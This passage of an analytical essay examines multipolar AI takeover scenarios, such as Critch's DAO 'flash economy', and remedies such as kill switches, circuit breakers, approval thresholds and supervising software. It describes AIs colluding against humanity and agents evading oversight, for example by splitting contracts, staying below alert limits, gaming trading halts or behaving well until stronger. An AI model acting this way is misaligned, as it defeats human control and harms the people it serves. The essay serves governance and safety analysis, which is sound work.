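Now suppose the leader is growing so fast that its chance of winning will be 90% next month. War will then be worth 80 units to it, and it will reject any division that leaves the rival more than 20. The rival can get 30 by fighting today, so it should attack at once unless something prevents the leader from breaking the agreement later.

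Fortification might solve this problem. If defence is much easier than attack, even a larger neighbour cannot win, and the borders hold even if the neighbours don't trust each other. Critch's DAOs fortify their sectors, but they also expand as fast as they can, so the agreement would be most fragile before the defences are built.

With three DAOs, any two can also join against the third. If each holds a third of the Earth, two allies could conquer the remaining sector and split it, gaining a sixth of the planet each. They would refrain only if they expected to lose more than that in the war, or feared each other afterwards. The weakest DAO would have good reason to help whichever neighbour was under attack, because it might be next.

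A failed agreement would not necessarily help people. Clarke and Martin also imagine a version of the production web in which automated firms keep trying to cheat each other until they fight a war that kills humanity as a side effect.

### Could rivals act as one?

Some researchers think that sufficiently capable AIs would solve these bargaining problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded an AI risk research institute, argued in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that 20 superintelligent systems with different goals would naturally cooperate and leave humanity out. They could reason about each other's code, which people could not reliably do. He thought any group of sufficiently intelligent agents could probably behave like a single agent.

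Research on "open-source game theory" shows how this might work. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Two programs that can read each other's code could each follow the rule "cooperate if I can prove that the other program will cooperate with me, and otherwise defect". A theorem of mathematical logic lets both find a proof, even though each program's choice depends on the other's, so they cooperate. Critch showed that this can work even for programs with limited computing time. The rule also protects them against a program that always defects, because they can't prove that it will cooperate and so they defect too.

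Applying this result to the DAOs would be hard. Their objectives are opaque, and nobody knows how to prove in advance what a modern AI system will do. A DAO could also show its rivals one program and secretly run another. To prevent this, the rivals would have to inspect each other's computers, which might reveal military secrets.

Kosoy suggested in the comments on Critch's post that uncooperative AIs could overcome some of these obstacles by changing themselves. A system might become more cooperative if it saw even a small chance that its rivals would do the same. More radically, rivals could build a shared successor that serves all their goals. If two DAOs had a 60% and a 40% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources, fighting would give them an expected 48% and 32% of the original total. A successor that divided the resources 60 to 40 would give both more. The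 DAOs would still have to design the successor together, check that neither had hidden a preference in it, and switch themselves off at the same time.

Whether cooperating DAOs amount to one actor depends on how much their agreement covers. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom allowed that a strong set of global norms could count as a singleton if it included effective means of enforcement. A shared successor would clearly be a singleton, but three DAOs that respect borders and have no common authority probably would not, since one of them might break the agreement at any time.

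Human influence depends largely on whether any DAO would gain by siding with people against the others. In the first months one might, because DAOs need builders, customers and permits, and a government could reward a DAO that revealed what its rivals were doing. In the second year people have little left to offer. An agreement between DAOs could then be fragile and still leave no room for human influence.

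The draft paper *The Polarity Problem* suggests that multipolar outcomes are likely to be safer for humanity than unipolar ones. This seems reasonable while rival systems need human allies and at least some have goals compatible with human survival. It is much less persuasive for the end of Critch's story, in which three systems compete for land and resources and none needs people.

The number of systems matters less to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tells a detailed story about a single AI taking over, but they do not rely on its details. In the book's online *Resources for Part II*, they caution that each choice in such a story can seem plausible while the whole path remains very unlikely. They also think an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. If they are right, arguing too long about whether one AI or three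 would take over may be a mistake. But this reasoning assumes that the systems' goals leave no place for people, so it cannot settle what would happen if some systems were aligned.

### How much human folly each story needs

A comment on Critch's post compares the stories by how badly people have to fail. Its author appears to be Martin, who later referred to his "old discussion" of the production web. The argument has three premises:

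1. In a slow story, people keep using dangerous systems for years, although they can see the danger and still have time to stop. History offers no exact precedent for such a failure, though the comment mentions the Covid response, the approach of the Second World War and the Cuban Missile Crisis as partial ones.
2. In a fast story, the systems turn dangerous suddenly, so people need not be as foolish for disaster to follow.
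3. If takeoff is slow enough, the danger from a single system becomes minimal. The danger from several systems falls less, because trade and competition can still lead people to give up control gradually.

According to the comment, slowing takeoff reduces the risk of multipolar failure but reduces the single-system risk much more, so if takeoff were slow enough, multipolar failure would become the main danger.

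Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose a fast takeoff carries a 20% risk of takeover by one system and a 12% risk of takeover by several, and a slow takeoff reduces these risks to 2% and 8%. The total risk falls from 32% to 10%, but the share that comes from several systems rises from 38% to 80%. Slowing down would still be well worth it, even though most of the remaining risk would come from trade and competition.

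The first premise is open to dispute. Clarke and Martin discuss two precedents that suggest opposite answers. Governments have treated nuclear weapons with great caution since 1945, because the harm is immediate and obvious. But they kept burning fossil fuels for decades after scientists warned of climate change, because the benefits came first and the harm was spread over everyone. The production web is more like fossil fuels, since it brings cheap goods long before it threatens anyone's survival, and people could fail to stop it without being unusually stupid.

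The flash economy falls between the other two stories. In the single-system story, almost nobody outside one laboratory has a chance to make a mistake. In the flash economy, companies sign contracts with DAOs for months, and officials could use their existing powers to intervene before the guarded facilities are finished. People therefore have to fail more often than in the single-system story, but for months instead of years.

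Martin later criticised confident predictions of multipolar disaster, in response to Critch's statement that every human institution will probably fail or become "fully dehumanized" by around 2040. Martin lists several ways events could go differently. Governments would have their own AI advisers, and a political candidate could ask one of them whether the production web would kill everyone. Police could arrest people who traded with rogue systems. The leading project might have no close rivals, or a few leaders might agree to avoid a race. The web might also end up giving people a small share of its output and expanding elsewhere.

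He considers each possibility more or less independent and more than 1% likely. If all seven were independent and had a 1% chance, the chance that at least one came true would be only about 7%; at 20% each, it would be 79%. His list is therefore a good argument against treating disaster as nearly certain, but for it to show that disaster is unlikely, some of the possibilities would have to be both much more likely than 1% and enough to prevent it.

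Martin also thinks someone reasoning this way in 1830 would have predicted that competition would keep wages from ever rising. He compares predictions of multipolar collapse with past forecasts of disaster from overpopulation, which underestimated how people would respond. He finds the comparison much weaker for a takeover by misaligned AI, because that story has one clear mechanism. Critch could answer that a social process can also have a clear mechanism, but he would have to show that the mechanism keeps working when governments try to interrupt it.

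### What researchers expected

In June 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey that asked researchers in AI safety and governance how likely different scenarios were. Of the 135 people they invited, 75 responded. The question assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had already occurred, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Respondents then divided their probability between possible causes. The averages were:

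| Scenario | Average probability |
|---|---|
| A single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 16% |
| Many systems seek influence and eventually take over | 16% |
| Many systems pursue easily measured goals, and people gradually lose influence | 18% |
| War or deliberate misuse | 26% |
| Other | 25% |

These figures apply only if a catastrophe happens. A respondent who saw a 10% chance of catastrophe and gave the average answer of 16% for takeover by one system would see a 1.6% chance of such a takeover overall.

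The survey had no separate category for the flash economy or the production web. Its two scenarios with many systems come from Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, and both are slow. The results therefore suggest that respondents did not regard a single system as the main danger, but they give no estimate of how likely several systems are to take over within months. The results are also more than five years old, and the people who chose to work on AI safety in 2021 were probably more worried about AI than most experts.

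In late 2023, Katja Grace and co-authors conducted a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, including a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals. The answers don't show which scenario the researchers thought most likely, and the survey did not compare one fast system with many.

### Differences in practice

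Someone watching for a single-system takeover would look inside a few laboratories for a sudden jump in test results, unexplained use of computing power or attempts to escape monitoring. Outsiders could see the signs of a flash economy more easily, since DAOs buy shares, apply for permits and hire builders. But those signs would look less suspicious, because each deal might be legal and profitable.

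Clarke and Martin expect early accidents from systems with crude goals, and these could provide further warning. One of their examples is an automated factory that colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. But a system that can plan far ahead may behave well until it is stronger because it foresees that people would catch it. A lack of accidents would then be poor evidence of safety, whether there is one system or many.

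The government would also have to negotiate with different parties. To prevent takeover by one system, it might need an agreement with a handful of developers, and perhaps with one rival state. After CoinMart has published its software, the government would have to deal with many parties, either DAO founders it may not be able to find or the mining and construction companies that the DAOs need.

Stopping the leading system could prevent a single-system takeover if no other project were close behind, but in the flash economy, rivals would take over the stopped system's orders. Aligning a single system would help most if it kept its lead, because it could then protect people from later, less friendly systems. Kosoy suspected that aligned AIs would in any case need a significant head start over unaligned ones.

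With many systems, how much alignment helps depends on whether one bad system is enough to cause disaster or one good system is enough to prevent it. Suppose each of ten systems has a 90% chance of being aligned, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are aligned is only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%, but at least one almost certainly is. If a single misaligned DAO can use up the world's oxygen, safety depends on the 35% chance that all ten are aligned. If aligned DAOs can detect and contain a misaligned one, people are much safer than with one system.

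Assuming independence is optimistic for Critch's DAOs, because they all start with the same bargaining software. If they share its flaws completely, either all ten are aligned or none is, and ten protect people no better than one.

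## Which remedies still work at machine speed

A rule set in advance can remove most of the response time. For example, an exchange's computers can halt trading as soon as prices fall by 7% because people made that decision years earlier. But such a rule works only against trouble that the people who wrote it foresaw, and firms can learn to get around it.

### Human approval

The most direct way to keep control is to have a person approve everything agents do. Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her June 2026 speech that relying on a person for every action was unlikely to be realistic. If it takes five minutes to review a deal, one person can review 96 in an eight-hour day. A company whose agents make 100,000 deals a day would need more than 1,000 reviewers. If only the largest 0.1% of deals needed approval, one person could almost keep up.

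Discussing thresholds of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) argues that if reviewers see too few deals, agents act unchecked when it matters most, and if reviewers see too many, they start to approve everything. A reviewer who cannot follow an agent's reasons also approves blindly, which makes somebody liable without giving anybody control. An agent could also split one large contract into hundreds of small ones that need no approval. Approval is therefore most useful for decisions that are hard to split and hard to undo, such as opening a mine.

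Breeden also asked whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She posed this as a question for simulations, along with whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, went further in September by calling for a kill switch, according to Popowicz's *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (2026). He expected that formal regulation might follow, but wrote that "credible points of intervention" had to come first, quoted in The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see 'sharper correction', Bank of England warns*.

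### Automatic halts

American stock markets have two kinds of automatic halt. One pauses trading in a single stock for five minutes. The other, the market-wide circuit breaker, dates from 1988, the year after the October 1987 crash. It now depends on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops all stock trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the day.

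The pauses for single shares worked poorly on the morning of 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy caused heavy selling at the opening. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by about 26%, while the biggest fund tracking the same index fell by only about 8%. Dealers price a fund from the shares it holds. When many of those shares had paused or not yet opened, dealers couldn't price the fund or protect themselves against a loss, so they stopped buying. Some funds resumed trading at a restricted price, then reached their limit and paused again. The exchanges later changed the auctions that end a pause so that the price can move further before trading resumes.

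The market-wide breaker did better in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. It halted trading on four days.

| Date | Halt began | Fall in the S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, and the index never reached the 13% limit. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm, though some of its members ran the system they were judging. The halts gave people time to think, but the news was still bad when trading resumed, and on three of the four days the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt.

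China's experience was much worse. On 4 January 2016, the first trading day under its new circuit breaker, an index of 300 large companies fell by 5%, triggering a 15-minute halt. A few minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached 7% and the market closed for the day. The same thing happened on 7 January, within half an hour of the opening. Regulators suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

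Many people blamed a "magnet effect", which the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam had described in a 1994 theoretical paper. Investors who fear that a halt will trap them sell before it starts, and their selling brings the halt closer. China's two limits were only two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first two American limits, so after the first halt anyone who needed cash had good reason to sell quickly. But investors also had other reasons to sell, because China's currency was weakening and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The index lost about a fifth of its value that month, mostly on the two days with halts, but it fell further in the weeks after regulators suspended the breaker. The breaker probably increased the losses on those two days, but it doesn't explain the whole decline. The American halts are weak evidence against a magnet effect, because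 three of the four came within six minutes of the opening, before many investors could have reacted to the approaching limit.

Brunnermeier expects AI traders to treat a halt as one more rule to exploit. They could strengthen the magnet effect, set off a halt to lock out rivals, or prepare for the auction that ends it. He gives no example of this happening.

He is more sceptical about a kill switch for AI trading. Suddenly shutting off the programs would interrupt traders halfway through offsetting their risks, set off demands for more collateral and remove most of the market's standing offers to buy and sell. In the simulation with the false news report, freezing the agents' orders did no such damage, but other traders were always ready to buy. In a real market where agents had replaced those traders, a freeze could halt trading.

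### Slower trading and slower takeovers

Governments can also slow the process down at all times instead of stopping it in an emergency. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied how traders profit from gaps between the prices of E-mini futures and the main S&P 500 fund. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each hardly changed. Traders had spent heavily on speed to compete for the same profits. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between New York and Chicago, which cut the round-trip time for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13.

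The three economists proposed frequent batch auctions. Instead of matching each order as it arrives, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. A small lead in speed is then useful only if news arrives just before the interval ends:

share of news on which speed matters = speed advantage ÷ length of interval.

Under continuous trading, a trader who is 0.1 milliseconds faster than a rival always wins the race to trade on news. With batch auctions every 100 milliseconds, that lead matters for only one piece of news in 1,000. Brunnermeier says batch auctions also make it harder for AI traders to collude, because none can quickly spot and punish a rival that undercuts the rest.

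A large market can match orders in batches. Taiwan's stock exchange did so for many years, eventually every five seconds, before it switched to continuous trading in March 2020. But exchanges earn money by selling fast connections, and an exchange that adopts batches while its competitors don't may lose customers who want to trade immediately. A speed bump is a milder measure. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. This gives the exchange time to update some waiting orders before a faster trader can take advantage of an old price.

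None of this would help much against slower feedback. The simulated agents that crashed a market after a false report took four minutes to make each decision, so holding an auction ten times a second would have changed little. In a flash economy, the transfers that matter take days or weeks. A rule could require anyone who buys a controlling stake to wait 60 days before using the votes. The wait has to begin when the buyer acquires the votes. Beanstalk's waiting period failed because it began earlier, when the proposal was submitted.

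A 60-day delay on each purchase of a company works best when each purchase depends on the last. If a buyer needs each company's assets as security for a loan to buy the next, five purchases take at least 300 days. A buyer with enough cash could make all five at once and wait only 60 days. To prevent this, the rule would have to limit how many pending purchases one buyer can have at a time, and officials would have to know when several buyers were really one.

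Delays can also prevent good deals. Knight Capital needed $400 million within days of its trading error, and investors might have refused to provide it if they'd had to wait two months for any say in the company. Lawmakers would probably exempt rescues, but buyers could abuse the exemption. The DAOs in Critch's story leak damaging facts about companies to make them more willing to deal. They could do the same to push a company close to failure, then buy it under the exemption.

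### Boundaries around agent markets

Trouble in a slower market still spreads to everyone connected to it. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose limiting those connections by making the boundary between agent markets and the human economy less permeable. A completely sealed agent market would be useless, because its agents could not buy or sell anything people want. Designers therefore have to choose which kinds of exchange to allow, and Tomašev and colleagues expect that choice to vary by sector.

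One suggested remedy is a separate currency for agents, with some human oversight of its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose agents hold the equivalent of $10 billion in such a currency, and exchanges may convert at most $100 million a day. In a panic, the agents would need at least 100 days to withdraw everything, instead of a few hours. GasCoin in Critch's story is also a currency for agents, but nobody limits its conversion, and CoinMart wants as many transactions as possible.

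The main difficulty, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, is that no single participant controls permeability. If one company keeps its agents behind a boundary while its suppliers and customers let theirs trade freely, it loses business, and trouble still reaches it through them.

*Distributional AGI Safety*, which several of the same researchers published in December 2025, adds a reason to regulate the market as well as the agents in it. General ability might first appear in a group of agents with different skills, even though no single agent has it. Testing each agent separately would then miss what the group can do. Critch's DAOs could develop this way, since they buy computing power, share methods and divide up the work. The paper recommends closed or partly closed agent markets with auditable records, reputations for agents and rules for their transactions. Like the earlier paper, it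 proposes measures without testing them.

Payment systems already provide part of what is needed to control AI agents. Denton (2025), in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, suggests that banks and card networks could work as a kill switch by refusing an agent's payments. Denton works on payments at the Bank of England but was giving a personal view. Other proposed tools are a register of wallets that agents control, limits on what each wallet can spend, and powers, prepared before an emergency, to cut agents off. Crypto wallets would escape some of these controls, but Denton points out that most suppliers and workers still want ordinary money, so officials could watch the places where people exchange one for the other. That applies well to the early part of Critch's story, because carpenters need money that their grocers accept.

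A spending limit would miss much of the DAOs' influence unless the register also recorded the contracts they had arranged. The DAOs mostly arrange deals between other companies and take a cut. A DAO could bring together a mine, a builder and a robot maker while very little money passed through its own wallet. It could also offer them research instead of cash.

Brunnermeier would keep a separate trading venue for slow, simple orders, so that some trading could continue if the AI-dominated venue had to close. He thinks this fallback would make a kill switch much more credible. But splitting the market would make it harder for buyers and sellers to find each other every day. Cutting the link between markets during a panic can also do harm, as may have happened when the link between futures and funds broke on 6 May 2010. Critch worries that people often repair faults in tightly connected systems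 by adding more tight connections.

### Supervision by software

If agents make too many deals for people to follow, other software could follow them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield proposed a way to organise this in 2019, which they called regulatory markets:

1. A government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they will achieve these results.
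3. Every AI company has to choose and pay one of them.
4. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, including software that checks other software.
5. The government inspects the regulators and withdraws the licence of any that fails.

This would be faster than legislation, because a private regulator could update its software overnight. The weak point is the third step, since a company may choose the most lenient regulator. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with the highest rating later suffered heavy losses. Clark and Hadfield rely on the government to prevent this by measuring results. That is possible for car accidents, which happen often, but much harder for a loss of control that nobody has seen before, because a careless regulator would have the same clean record as a careful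 one until control was lost.

Brunnermeier warns that market agents could learn which transactions attract scrutiny and which tests they can predict. He suggests that nobody should release an AI model until the supervisor has a more capable one. This rule would be hard to apply while private laboratories build the best models, because the supervisor would depend on the companies it supervises.

The supervisor's software may also have the same blind spots as the software it checks. Suppose that a company's own checks miss 10% of harmful deals and the supervisor's checks miss 10% too. If *c* is the correlation between their mistakes, the share of harmful deals that both miss is

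0.1² + *c* × 0.1 × 0.9.

If the two checks' mistakes are unrelated, *c* is zero and 1% of harmful deals get past both. With *c* at 0.68, the value implied by the AI forecasters in the earlier prediction-market study, about 7% get past both, so the second check catches less than a third of those the first missed. Brunnermeier would require firms to use different kinds of AI. Supervisors could do the same for their own checks and base at least one on simple counts, such as how much copper a buyer has ordered, without using a language model.

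### Less pressure to compete

Inspection is of little use if companies can't pause for it without falling behind their rivals. No company would fall behind if they all paused, so *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* treats the danger as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules so that self-interested participants produce a good result.

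Critch wants to lower competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce demonstrably more cooperative ways of dealing. He says researchers still have to work out what level is tolerable in each industry, and what the people involved would need to see before they accepted a new arrangement. He also points to "high-reliability organisations" that social scientists have studied, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Their routines for checking and reporting errors keep them safe even when staff change, so these routines are robust agent-agnostic processes that protect people.

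The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows how an agreement can reduce the risk of going first. It took effect only after at least 11 countries, with two-thirds of the world's consumption of these chemicals, had ratified it. Members then restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members. A government could join without fear of giving up an industry alone. Staying out became expensive, and every UN member eventually joined.

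AI companies could similarly promise to pause for inspection once firms with, say, 90% of the market had signed. They might need an exemption from competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output. But ozone was an easier case because few companies made the chemicals, substitutes soon appeared, and cheating saved a member only a little money. An AI company that secretly skipped its inspections in a fast-growing economy could gain a lasting lead. The protocol also took more than 15 months from signature to entry into force, longer than the whole first year of Critch's story.

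### The story with the remedies in place

Suppose that governments had adopted all these remedies before day 1. To estimate when an alert based on transaction volume would go off, assume that DAOs start with 0.01% of all transactions and that their share doubles at regular intervals until it reaches 50% on day 150. Their share would pass 1% on day 81 and 10% on day 122.

| Remedy | When it would first act | Likely effect |
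|---|---|---|
| Register of agents' wallets | By day 30 | Officials know about the first five DAOs and who deployed them |
| Compulsory inspection of upgrades | By day 37 | DAOs have to wait before they use better bargaining software |
| Supervising software with an alert at 1% of transactions | Day 81 | Officials learn how fast DAO deals are spreading |
| Batch auctions and speed bumps | About day 90 | Little, because the DAOs profit from good predictions more than from speed |
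| Human approval for mines and fortified sites | Before day 180 | Construction waits for a decision |
| Delay on the use of controlling stakes | Months 6 to 12 | The housing project starts about two months later |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | Perhaps never | None, unless share prices collapse |

The circuit breaker has the best record of any remedy in the table, but it would probably do nothing here because it responds to falling prices, and companies prosper for most of the story. Batch auctions have the most precise theory behind them but would hardly matter either. Rules on physical projects and on the spread of the DAOs themselves would be more useful, though nobody has tried most of them on AI agents.

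If officials needed five weeks to act on the day 81 alert, as the SEC did after the 2010 crash, their order would take effect on day 116. If the alert came at 10% instead, the order would take effect on day 157, after the DAOs had made arrangements with almost every major company. If the alert automatically froze new DAO contracts for a month, the freeze would start on day 81. The earlier date also helps because by day 90 many DAOs can model human institutions extremely reliably, and they might then keep their visible share below the limit by trading through other companies. An unpublished limit that officials drew at random between 0.5% and 2% would be harder to avoid.

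Inspecting upgrades could change the story most, because the DAOs depend on research they begin after their first week of bargaining to become more capable. It would also be the hardest rule to enforce, since CoinMart's software is open source and anyone could improve a copy on a rented computer without telling an inspector.

### When a halt is hard to use

DAOs and their partners could move to a country without these rules, as companies do in one version of the slow production web. Relocation would weaken rules on trading more than rules on mines, land and construction, because a wallet can move in seconds but a copper deposit or a housing estate can't. The country with looser rules would still have its own deposits, so other countries would have to refuse to supply it. Such a trade ban could work while the DAOs depended on imported equipment, such as the machines that print the most advanced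 chips, which only one company, in the Netherlands, makes. It would have little effect once the network made everything it needed. The ban would also have to be ready in advance, given how long the Montreal Protocol took.

A halt is harder still if it cuts off food or power. Brunnermeier compares a kill switch in a society that depends on AI trading with a shutdown of electronic payments, which cash could not replace. How long people can endure a halt depends on what they have stored and on what still works without the machines. If a city has *s* days of food and other suppliers can provide a fraction *f* of what it normally eats, the stocks last

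*s* / (1 − *f*) days.

If food stocks cover six days and there are no other suppliers, a halt has to end before the stocks run out. If human-run suppliers can still deliver 70% of the normal supply, the stocks last 20 days, which may be long enough to put people back in charge of the rest. Governments could keep *f* high by requiring part of the supply of every necessity to stay outside the automated network. That part would cost more, and the pressure to cut it would grow each year that nothing went wrong.

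Breeden asked similar questions about cyberattacks on banks, including whether important firms should keep completely separate backup systems or be able to rebuild their main ones quickly from scratch. Another possibility was for one institution to take over another's basic functions, as in a programme Ukraine began in 2022. An electricity company would find this harder than a bank, because it would need spare power stations as well as spare computers. Officials could also test a halt by switching off one region's automated suppliers for a day. If the test failed, they would learn that they had already lost some of their control, while there was still time to restore it.

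A rule triggered by harm would not respond to the free houses and cheap goods. An alert could instead measure quantities, such as the share of an industry's land, energy or machines that software buys without human approval. This would catch a flash economy that made everyone richer, but also a harmless ordering system that spread quickly because it was good. Officials would have to investigate many successful companies that had done nothing wrong, and voters waiting for a free house would want the investigations to stop.

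Denton considers it an advantage that governments could relax limits on agents' payments if fears proved exaggerated. In Critch's story, they would face strong demands to do so in about the fifth month, when the benefits were obvious and the guarded facilities were planned but not yet built. A legislature could make the limits harder to relax by requiring a long notice period before anyone raised them. It could also issue agents permits that expire after 90 days, so that the DAOs would lose permission to continue if officials could not agree to renew them.
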